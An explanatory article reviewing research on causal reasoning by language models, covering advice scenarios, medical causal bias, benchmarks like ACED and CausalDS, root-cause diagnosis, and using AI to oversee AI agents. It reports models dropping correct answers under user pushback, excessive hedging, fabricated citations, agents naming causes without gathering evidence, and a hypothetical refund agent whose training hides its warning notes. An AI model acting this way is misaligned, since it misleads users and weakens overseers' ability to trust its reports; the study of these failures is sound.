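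However, the sentence names the topic that earns points on the scale, and Okumura did not compare it with a plain "please think again." None of the scenarios contained good causal evidence, so a model that doubted causation whenever it was asked to reconsider would have scored perfectly.

Other limits make the exact percentages uncertain:

- All six scenarios concern the adoption of AI in organisations.
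- The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models under test.
- Okumura was the only human rater, and checked 50 answers, all of them management answers from Claude Opus 4.7. The two sets of scores agreed in 90% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but one point is enough to separate a 1 from a 2.
- Ten answers to the same prompt tell us less than answers to ten different prompts would.

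### When silence about cause makes advice bad

A low score means that certain words are missing from an answer. The recommendation may still be right.

Suppose an action costs 20 and brings a gain of 100 if the link is causal, but nothing otherwise. If there is a 30% chance that the link is causal, the expected result of trying it is

0.3 × 100 − 20 = +10.

Trying it is worthwhile, and would be at any chance of success above 20%. A model that says "adopt it" without mentioning causation has therefore made the right recommendation.

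This changes if the action can do harm. A pure direction error wastes the cost and nothing more, as when a firm cancels inspections that merely follow incidents. Harm is possible when the supposed cause is really a response that keeps the problem down. Big fires bring many fire engines, so the number of engines correlates with the damage, but a city that sent fewer engines would have worse fires. Let r be the chance that the link is reversed in this way and H the harm that acting would then do. The expected result becomes

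0.3 × 100 − 20 − r × H = 10 − r × H.

With r at 20%, the action breaks even if the harm is 50:

| Harm if the direction is reversed | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10 |
| 25 | +5 |
| 50 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 |

Silence about the link's uncertainty can also mislead someone who has a choice of actions, even when no harm is possible. A manager who takes the link for certain expects a net gain of 80 from acting on it. If another action at the same cost would bring a sure gain of 50, or 30 net, the manager will pass it up for one with an average net gain of only 10.

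The most valuable part of causal caution may be the proposal of a check. Suppose a small trial costs 5 and reliably shows whether the action works before the company spends the 20. The expected result is then

0.3 × (100 − 20) − 5 = +19,

which beats the +10 from acting at once. In the worst row of the table, where acting at once loses 10 on average, a trial that does a tenth of the harm still comes out at +17. The advice to test first turns a bad decision into a good one.

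Okumura's scale only partly captures this. An answer that asked for a control group would score 3. One that told the manager to start with a single team and expand if it went well would probably score 0 or 1, even though starting small limits the loss. Nobody graded the recommendations themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment how many were bad.

### Headlines, treatments and medical claims

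An earlier study, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco et al., 2024), tested another kind of request that invites causal language. It asked three models to act as journalists and write a headline for each of 100 research abstracts about spurious correlations. Three of the researchers then classified the headlines by hand. GPT-4o mini turned the correlation into causation in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22% that a previous study had found in human-written press releases.

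In a second version, the prompt implied that the user already believed the link was causal. All three models then wrote more causal headlines. The increase was 17% for GPT-4o mini and smaller for the others. Claude still exaggerated less than the other two models had without the hint.

Some of these headlines are plainly jokes, such as one about a balloon meme that "Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", and few readers would act on them. The human figure is not a close comparison, since ordinary press releases report on research that could be true. The effect of the hint is a more useful result, because people who ask for advice often reveal what they already believe.

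Medical requests carry more risk. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave the same three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients. Each list stated who took a treatment and who recovered. The treatment made no difference in any list. In one example, 40% of the patients who took the pill recovered, as did 40% of those who didn't. The models had to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

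| Model | Median rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

A rating of 50 may have meant "I can't tell", although the instructions defined it as "quite effective". For established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, a model might also sensibly have given its training data more weight than a short list of patients. But that doesn't explain the ratings for invented treatments, which were at least as high. The models date from 2024, and the prompts did not tell them to work through the numbers. A current reasoning model can easily compare two recovery rates, so the results reflect quick answers more than what models can now do.

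Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight somewhat older models about 17 causal claims of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and six unsupported. Each model rejected between one and three of the six unsupported claims. Five of the eight got 12 answers right, one more than a model would get by always answering yes.

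The wording of the request may explain part of this, since it told each model to imagine being a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". That phrase presupposes the conclusion, much as Okumura's managers did. The study had only six unsupported claims and no neutral wording for comparison, so it cannot show how much the wording mattered.

Models can also overstate how widely a finding applies when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the findings more broadly than the researchers had, even when prompted to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. A finding about one group of patients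 can then reach readers as advice for everyone. Policy advice has the same problem, since a finding from one country may not hold in another, as the EconCausal results showed.

### Models that give way when challenged

Conversations about advice rarely end with the first answer, so CausalT5k, Geng and colleagues' large collection of causal traps, includes versions in which the user pushes back. Its standard is also stricter than Okumura's scale. When the evidence is insufficient, the model must name the flaw, ask the question that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the causal claim. In the meetings scenario, a good question would be whether the department had decided to hold fewer meetings before it bought the agents. A model that names the flaw but still endorses the claim fails, though it could score 2 on Okumura's scale.

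The published results on pressure come from a smaller, earlier set of 304 cases. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested two kinds of pressure. In one, the user argued for the flawed claim, and this had almost no effect on most models. In the other, the user gave no argument and told the model, "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

| Model | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
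|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100.0% |

Chang identifies the model in the third row as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Geng and colleagues call it Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear which version collapsed. Some of the correction rates are based on very few cases. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had only about six wrong answers to correct.

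Geng and colleagues conclude that more capable models give in more easily to a user's doubts. Five models are too few to establish that, and GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the table, abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers. The results do show that a model's first answer can be far more reliable than the one it gives after a user expresses doubt.

Models can also fail by being too cautious, because a manager who is told "it depends" about every action doesn't learn which ones to avoid. Chang found that GPT-5.2, given 100 questions about what would have happened otherwise, replied 92% of the time that the answer depended on missing information. In another breakdown in the same paper, only 15% of the model's answers are classed as excessive hedging, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

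### Whether people notice

Bad causal advice does less damage if the recipient spots the mistake. None of the studies here measured how often people do, and the indirect evidence is discouraging.

Okumura cites a randomised trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, all skilled professionals working in their own field. Using AI on tasks beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgement by 19 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to overreliance. The result is not specific to causal errors, though, and consultants who distrust an AI's wrong arithmetic may not also distrust its wrong causal claims.

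*Show Me How* (2025) studied people using a chatbot that expanded on suggestions about what they could change to get a different outcome. It reports that novices who knew little about the flaws of language models tended to accept the chatbot's answers, while informed users were more careful. The study did not measure over-reliance directly, so this is an impression from watching people use the system.

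*Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) cites earlier research in which general readers often could not tell a hedged causal claim, such as "may reduce", from a statement that two things are correlated. A model that only adds "may" is therefore unlikely to put most users on their guard, which supports Okumura's decision not to count a vague reservation as caution.

Experts also describe correlations as causes in their writing. In the same study, a trained classifier found a causal claim in the conclusions of 31% of 81,132 observational studies. A user who checks a model's advice against the abstract of such a study may find the same overstatement.

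### Asking the model to look again

The cheapest remedy is Okumura's follow-up sentence, but Chang's results show that a second look can also destroy good answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the model drops, and g the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A second look raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × g > a × b.

For GPT-5.2, the left side is 7.9 percentage points and the right side is 11.2, so the challenge lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points. With the same b and g, the challenge would have raised its accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of the first answers had been right.

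Okumura's sentence is probably less harmful than "I suspect you are wrong", because it directs the model to a topic without implying that the answer was mistaken. Nobody has measured how often it makes a model retract a sound causal claim. Until somebody does, it seems safer to ask for information than for a verdict, because the reply is useful whether or not the first answer was right. A manager could ask what else might explain the result, and what the records would contain if that explanation were true.

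Including the evidence in the first request and leaving the decision open would be better still. The consulting-firm scenario did this, and three of the four models then needed no second prompt.

### A separate checker

Okumura proposes that one AI system write the recommendation and another, free from the pressure to produce a plan, examine its causal claims. Okumura did not test this, but Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, tested a similar setup on 1,000 cases. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each answer without seeing the correct one and judged whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. In the strongest version, GPT-4o also named the type of trap and had the first model draw a causal graph before concluding.

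| Model | Right before the audit | Change after the audit | Detected errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | +9.7 points | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2% | +8.0 points | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9% | +0.9 points | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | +0.9 points | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | −2.2 points | 47.9% |

The margin of error is about 3 points, so only the first two models clearly improved, and both were still wrong about half the time or more. The audit detected 77% to 91% of the errors, but about half of those remained in the final answer. The models also abandoned 21% to 32% of their right answers.

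How well the remedy appeared to work depended on the judge. When GPT-4o judged the responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled. When GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, it had spoiled 11 more than it corrected. An organisation that tests a checker with a weak judge may believe the checker works when it does harm.

All of these models are well behind current ones, and a stronger checker might do better. But even a stronger checker would miss wrong starting assumptions if it looked only for gaps between reasoning and conclusion. In 51 cases, no version of the audit helped any model, because the reasoning was consistent but started from a wrong assumption.

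### A causal graph that people can inspect

Drawing the graph at least makes the first step visible. In *Causal-Audit*, Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026) had small models build chains of effects from an action to an outcome. For each link, the model then judged whether actively increasing the first variable would change the second. The program discarded weak chains, worked out whether each remaining chain raised or lowered the outcome, and weighed them against each other.

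On questions about medical records, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 43.5% to 74.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only one point. The published accuracies are the best of several attempts. The medical answers came from associations in patient records rather than interventions, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better causal reasoning.

In the paper's worked example, the question is how the absence of fatigue and muscle aches affects the probability of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. According to the answer key, it lowers the probability. This is correct as a prediction, because patients without these symptoms are less likely to have the disease, but as a claim about an intervention it gets the causal direction wrong. The disease causes the fatigue, so relieving the fatigue would not remove the parasite.

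The model reached the expected answer through three chains:

- having no symptoms worsens general health, and better health raises the probability of Chagas, so the probability falls
- having no symptoms increases the risk factors for Chagas, so the probability rises
- having no symptoms increases the risk factors, which make infection more likely, and infection makes Chagas less likely, so the probability falls

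The first chain reaches the expected answer because two false links cancel out. The third depends on the claim that infection makes the disease less likely. The automatic audit scored the links it kept at about 0.9 to 1.0 out of 1.

The best argument for writing these chains down is that a doctor would reject them in seconds. Without the graph, the doctor would have seen only a plausible answer. The example gives little reason to let a model check its own graph with nobody reading it.

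### Sources and outside facts

Readers can ask a model for sources, but those need checking too. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, only 28 of the 48 papers Gemini Pro cited existed, and no other model did better. Newer systems that work from supplied documents are much more faithful to those documents. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and asked for a word-for-word quotation to support each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims.

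However, the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the model's claims. Most of the others had partial support, and searching the same guideline sections for better quotations raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. So the model had usually not made its claims up, but the quotations it gave often left part of a claim unsupported, which a reader who didn't check them would miss. The published totals do not separate causal claims from other kinds. A careful reader of medical advice would check whether the quotation states that a treatment lowers the risk or only that patients who take it have a lower risk.

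For many business decisions, one outside fact is more useful than another check by a model. The manager in the meetings scenario could ask the department when its meetings began to fall. If the decline began before the agents arrived, the agents did not start it.

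## Finding a remedy by experiment

Where records leave the causal direction open, a single well-chosen experiment may settle it. For the firm that records incidents, inspections and paperwork, three causal graphs fitted the correlations equally well. Suppose head office now cancels some inspections at sites picked at random. Each graph predicts a different result:

| Causal graph | Incidents | Paperwork |
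|---|---|---|
| incidents → inspections → paperwork | No change | Change |
| incidents ← inspections ← paperwork | Change | No change |
| incidents ← inspections → paperwork | Change | Change |

Changing the amount of paperwork would be a worse experiment, because the first and third graphs both predict that nothing else would change.

The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on choices like this one. An agent (a model that can take actions and see their results) receives observational data and a limited number of interventions, each on a single variable. The benchmark compares the agent's choices with the smallest set of interventions that would determine the direction of every arrow. In *CausaLab* (2026), agents must also recover the equations that relate the variables.

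A manager can reduce incidents without knowing the whole causal graph, as long as they find an action that works. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find such an action.

### A failing system and 15 experiments

Each test case in ACED's main part simulates a production system whose output has dropped, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. The agent can read 26 signals and adjust about 25 controls. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the drop. Others relieve only its symptoms, do harm or have no effect.

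The agent has 32 turns and 15 experiments. In each turn, it can record how 400 units of the system are running, set any combination of controls on 400 new units, run code on the data collected so far, or give its answer. It sees the result of its last action and its own notes, but not the rest of the conversation.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation system delivers about 12 pulses of water a day, when the best setting is 25.6. The shortfall stops the plants from getting a micronutrient, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants. The remedy is to set irrigation to 25.6 pulses a day, which raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

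In ACED, the researchers assigned causal roles to the controls at random, so irrigation might cause the problem in one greenhouse and do nothing in another. Even an experienced grower who suspected the irrigation would be right only by luck. An agent therefore cannot recall the answer and has to find it by experiment. The scores may also understate how well models would do on familiar equipment, where background knowledge usually helps.

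### Scoring the remedy and the explanation

To score a recommendation, the researchers ran it on the hidden model and compared it with the best fix that a computer search could find:

benefit = (result with the agent's fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change).

A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9, and a harmful fix scores 0. If we treat the greenhouse figures as averages, a fix that raised the yield to 900 would score 210 / 350 = 0.6 and fail. To pass, the agent would have to raise the yield to at least 1,005.

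The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause (damaged leaves, in the greenhouse), listing the signals that correlate with the outcome without causing it, and saying whether raising each lever helps or hurts. The explanation passes if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. When there is only one lever, the three parts count equally, so wrongly saying whether raising it helps or hurts is enough to fail.

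GPT-6 Astra did best. Over three runs on 54 systems, it found a working fix for an average of 53% of them and also explained the problem correctly for 43%. The corresponding figures were 44% and 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 38% and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with freely downloadable weights did both less than 4% of the time.

### Nine ways for the records to mislead

Each system has one of nine causal structures, and for each structure, a different remedy based only on correlations would fail. The last three columns show how often each model found a working remedy.

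| Structure | How the records mislead | What works | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that shares a cause with the outcome looks like its cause | Change the setting at the start of the chain | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records include only cases that passed a filter | Compare experiments, not records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The helpful change looks harmful | Move the control against the correlation | 38% | 56% | 39% |
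| Instrument only | The cause itself is hidden | Find the one setting that affects it | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported figure but not the real result | Ignore that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Too little and too much are both bad | Find the best amount in between | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | The loss has two unrelated causes | Remedy each of them | 2% | 6% | 0% |
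| Synergy pair | Changing either of a pair of controls alone does little | Change them together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | Treat only the first group, and fix a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 come from 60 systems per structure. The figures for the GPT-6 models are much less certain because they come from only six systems per structure, each tried three times.

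None of ACED's nine structures has a control that people adjust in response to the outcome, as the firm adjusts its inspections, so ACED does not measure direction errors in the strict sense. An experiment would still expose such an error, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

Every model failed on two structures, competing causes and hidden subtypes, and both need more than one remedy. With competing causes, fixing one cause brings a real improvement, but an agent that stops there falls short of the 0.9 mark. With hidden subtypes, Opus 5.5 wrote the right policy for the two groups in three cases, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause.

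### When the helpful change looks harmful

The confounded reversal leads to a sign error, as in Simpson's paradox and in Xun's artificial worlds. An invented greenhouse shows how it works. A root disease that nobody records lowers the yield, and the growers give extra water to the beds that look worst. Let D be the severity of the disease, W the water and Y the yield, all measured as differences from their usual levels:

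W = D + e

Y = 20W − 50D

Here D and e are independent and each has variance 1. The growers' records will then show:

- variance of W = 1 + 1 = 2
- covariance of W and Y = 20 × 2 − 50 × 1 = −10
- slope when regressing Y on W = −10 / 2 = −5

In the records, yield is 5 units lower for each extra unit of water. But if someone intervenes to set the amount of water, each extra unit raises yield by 20 units.

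An agent that trusts the records will try less water. If it cuts the water by 3 units, the yield falls by 60, which is a strong hint to try more water instead. But the agent could conclude that the water was already at its best level and move on to the next control, missing the remedy even though it had tested the right control.

Opus 5.5 fixed 38% of these systems, compared with an average of 57% for the other five structures that don't require two controls or two remedies. GPT-6 Astra fixed 56% and GPT-6.1 Sol 39%, but that difference is only three of 18 attempts.

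### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the agent's final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of systems in which each model reached each step in its first run.

| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the problem |
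|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever and the helpful direction, but only about half of their investigations tried a working fix. Their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped earlier, testing a lever in the helpful direction for only 44% of the systems, but it tried a working fix for almost as many (39%).

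The first column may understate what some models did. It counts a test only if the agent changed the lever and nothing else, since otherwise nobody could tell which change had produced the result. An agent that changed three controls at once may have moved a lever without it counting as a test.

Once agents had run a working fix, they recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. Some of the other explanations merely left out a misleading signal, which would not matter to a grower who only wants the yield back. A wrong sign could matter a great deal if the grower adjusted the control further.

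Limited memory held back some of the models. When the researchers let agents see the full conversation, GPT-6 Astra's fix rate rose from 50% to 65% and Opus 5.5's from 39% to 52%, but the rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not clearly change. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised the share of systems that Opus 5.5 both fixed and explained from 17% to 30%. These gains are only suggestive, because results also vary between identical runs. In three such runs on the same systems, GPT-6.1 Sol both fixed and explained 43%, 22% and 31% of them.

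### A script that tests both directions

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses no language model:

1. Record the system once as it runs.
2. Rank the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome.
3. Test the top three, both above and below their usual levels.
4. Search for the best dose of the one or two that helped most.

The program fixed 51% of the 54 systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540, the program fixed 52.8% and Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. A program that chose controls and doses at random fixed 8.3%.

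Ranking by correlation works even though the test is designed to make correlations misleading, because the program uses the correlations only to choose what to test. A lever often correlates with the outcome, even if the correlation has the wrong sign, and testing both directions then shows which one is right.

The program had an advantage over the agents because it kept all its data in memory, but it could not explain the problem well and fixed none of the systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes. Still, someone using an agent to find a remedy could borrow the program's routine by telling the agent to try each promising control in both directions before dismissing it. The agent could then use its remaining experiments to test combinations, which the program handles badly. Chen and colleagues did not test this instruction.

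### When somebody else poses the question

A second part of ACED specified which causal relation agents should examine. Agents could request data or run interventions before answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether one named variable affects another. Guessing gets about half of these right. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one of three set-ups, which differed in whether the agent could write code and whether it worked in separate stages.

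| Model | Posed questions answered correctly, range over set-ups | Systems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96–100% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66–92% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62–94% | 53% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer almost any causal question it was asked, but it almost never repaired a system when it had to decide for itself what to test. People who ask for advice usually need a model to do the second, because they know that something has gone wrong but not which cause to ask about.

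The GPT-6 models are an exception to the pattern, since they were the best at repair but far from the best at the posed questions. The two parts of ACED also differ in more than who chooses the question, because the posed questions involve no hidden causes and ask for a yes or no, which is easier to get right than a dose. So the contrast fits the idea that choosing what to test is a separate skill, but it does not isolate that skill.

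Agents also did well on many decisions when the question stated the goal. With its best set-up, Opus 5.5 scored 94% on a mix of such decisions and requests to list all the causes or effects of a variable. The hardest decisions for the models as a group required improving one outcome without worsening another. In one, the agent had to find disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. The right choice was a wider blood test, which raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left false alarms about the same.

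### Knowing when the data cannot answer

Many people who want advice cannot run an experiment, and the best answer may then be that their data do not settle the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether agents recognise this. It generated stories that describe a causal graph in words, each with a table of simulated observational data, and let agents analyse the data with code. For some questions, the right response was to decline to answer.

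The researchers tested twelve models on an exam of 100 tasks based on real causal research and a harder one of 200, three times each. They counted only three errors in drawing the causal graph from the story, out of about 600 attempts. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models seldom get a causal direction wrong when a text states it clearly.

They went wrong at the next step, deciding what they could conclude from the graph. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so economists call the subsidy an instrument. With some further assumptions, an instrument can show how irrigation affects the farms where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision. Those farms may differ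 from the others, so the data do not determine the average effect over all farms.

Many models gave an answer even when the effect could not be determined. This accounted for 59% of the roughly 1,350 wrong answers that the researchers classed as reasoning errors, and most of these cases involved an instrument. In another 19%, the models declined to answer when an answer was possible, and in 17% they got the sign of the effect wrong.

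Some cases in the first group are closer to disagreements over assumptions than to mistakes. An economist might assume that irrigation has the same effect on every farm and then use the subsidy to estimate that effect. CausalDS marks this wrong because the assumption is not in the story. An adviser can properly rely on the assumption if they state it, but otherwise they overstate what the data show.

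The table gives results from the first exam for questions with a definite right answer. The model should have declined on almost all the questions in the last column.

| Model | Right when it gave an answer to an answerable question | Right about whether to decline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% |
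| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5% | 29.1% |

Most of these models would answer a client well when the question can be answered, but they would be just as confident on many questions that can't be answered. GPT-6 Astra is the exception, which suggests that the weakness is not permanent in language models. Only 16 of the exam's questions called for declining to answer, so small differences between models mean little.

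The models were often overconfident even when their estimates were good. Leban and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, and every model had trouble producing them. About three quarters of the ranges that missed the true effect were centred close to it but too narrow. A manager comparing two actions could therefore mistake a small difference between them for a reliable one.

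### Designing a study of a policy

Governments usually cannot assign tax cuts at random, so economists look for situations that resemble an experiment. The most common method, called difference-in-differences, is to compare changes. Suppose employment rises by 5% in a region that cuts taxes and by 3% in a similar region that does not. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, provided that employment in both regions would have changed by the same amount without the tax cut.

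In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can design such studies. They collected 744 published studies of real policies, gave models a description of each policy and its setting, and asked for a design that specified the method, the variables, the groups to compare and the assumptions. They scored each design by its similarity to the published one. To limit the influence of memorised papers, they used only the 74 papers from 2025 in the main test.

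GPT-5.1 did best of the 12 models working alone, scoring 0.578 out of 1. It scored only 49.3% on choosing the method, and no other model working alone scored more than 54.1% on that task. Always choosing difference-in-differences, which 42 of the 74 studies used, would have scored higher, at least 57%.

Shi and colleagues then split the work among seven agents, which proposed a theory, chose a method, ran it on made-up data and criticised the result. This raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665, but its score on choosing the method rose only to 51.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on choosing the method rose more, from 51.9% to 65.0%.

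A low score here does not always mean a bad design, because several methods may suit the same policy and a model loses marks for picking a sound alternative to the published one. All of the models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that before accepting a model's first choice of method, a policy adviser should ask what would have to be true for it to work.

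### Tracing faults in software and networks

Engineers already use agents to find the causes of technical failures, a task known as root-cause analysis. In a telephone network, hundreds of devices send alarms, and a fault in a radio module may have brought down the core network or the other way round. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* points out that a diagnosis is useful only if it gets the causal direction right. An engineer who repairs a module that failed because of a fault elsewhere will see the failure return.

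OpenRCA, an early test of this skill, contains 335 real software failures and 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved about 11% of the failures. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models still solve well under half.

Agents do better when they can choose what to look at. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains snapshots of 754 faults of 57 types, created in two cloud systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service. Every agent can query the same evidence with ordinary diagnostic tools. In one case, users report that payments are failing. The agent has to discover that the payment service depends on an order service and then read the order service's logs, which show that its database is rejecting all writes.

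A diagnosis counted as correct if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The 11 models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket service, and the best scores were 78% and 68%.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether each agent had collected the evidence for its diagnosis. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting that evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. Some agents never traced the failure to the component they blamed, or skipped the check that would have confirmed the cause.

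Other tests have found the same pattern. *DataTrace* reports that many correct diagnoses in a successor to OpenRCA lacked proper support. It also cites a study of software-repair agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unchecked process.

An agent may diagnose a fault correctly only because that fault usually produces the symptoms it sees. This does no harm if the repair works, but the agent would make the same diagnosis when the symptoms had an unusual cause. An engineer who sees only the diagnosis can't tell whether the agent relied on what is usual or on evidence from this case, but can ask it which log entry or measurement rules out the next most likely cause.

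The agents in Cloud-OpsBench could look at the system but not change it. In ACED, agents could try a remedy before recommending it, and once they had found one that worked, they seldom had to rely on an untested guess. An engineer with a test copy of the failing system could have a diagnostic agent apply the repair there first and check that the symptoms disappear.

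## Choosing interventions when AI helps oversee AI

The faulty system an engineer needs to repair may be an AI agent. An AI assistant can read the records of the agent's work, explain why the agent misbehaved, and propose a change to its training, its instructions or the team it works in. These records are hard to interpret. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent may carry on after a bad decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

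### A warning sign and its cause

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refunds. A limit on the number of steps is too tight, so in 200 of every 1,000 cases the agent skips checking the customer's order history. In 90% of those cases it writes "unverified" in its notes, and it never does so otherwise. It pays the wrong refund in 30% of the unchecked cases and 2% of the checked ones. The records then look like this:

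| | Cases | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "unverified" | 180 | 54 (30%) |
| Not marked | 820 | 22 (2.7%) |

An assistant reads the records and concludes that the agent skips checks because it can excuse itself by writing "unverified". It recommends training the agent not to write the word. This is a direction error, since skipping a check causes the agent to write it.

After the training, the notes are gone, but the agent still skips 200 checks and pays 76 wrong refunds. The company is worse off, because a reviewer who read the 180 marked cases used to find 54 of the wrong refunds, and one who reads 180 cases at random will find about 14. The training will still look like a complete success if the company judges it by counting notes.

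Each of the other three failures could also mislead the assistant:

| Failure | What holds | What the assistant concludes | The bad remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction error | Skipped checks lead to notes | Notes lead to skipped checks | Forbid the notes |
| False causation | Complicated orders lead to long replies and wrong refunds | Long replies lead to wrong refunds | Shorten the replies |
| Sign error | A reminder reduces skipped checks, but staff give it mainly to the most careless agents | The reminder increases skipped checks | Delete the reminder |
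| Failure to recall in reverse order | Tight step limits make agents skip checks | Asked why agents skip checks, the assistant does not think of the limit | Leave the limit alone |

None of the studies here isolates causal direction, so they don't show how often an assistant would make the first mistake. The closest evidence is about whether models can find the step where an agent went wrong, and whether their corrections work.

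### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents share a task. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This definition describes an intervention, but nobody reran the tasks to test this. Instead, three experts read the records and judged which step was decisive. The work took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

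The researchers then asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table averages their results over two kinds of system, with and without the right answer to the original task in the prompt.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Reading the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Reading one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

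GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent but barely better at naming the step. Newer models score higher on such tests, but the labels are a problem. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined.

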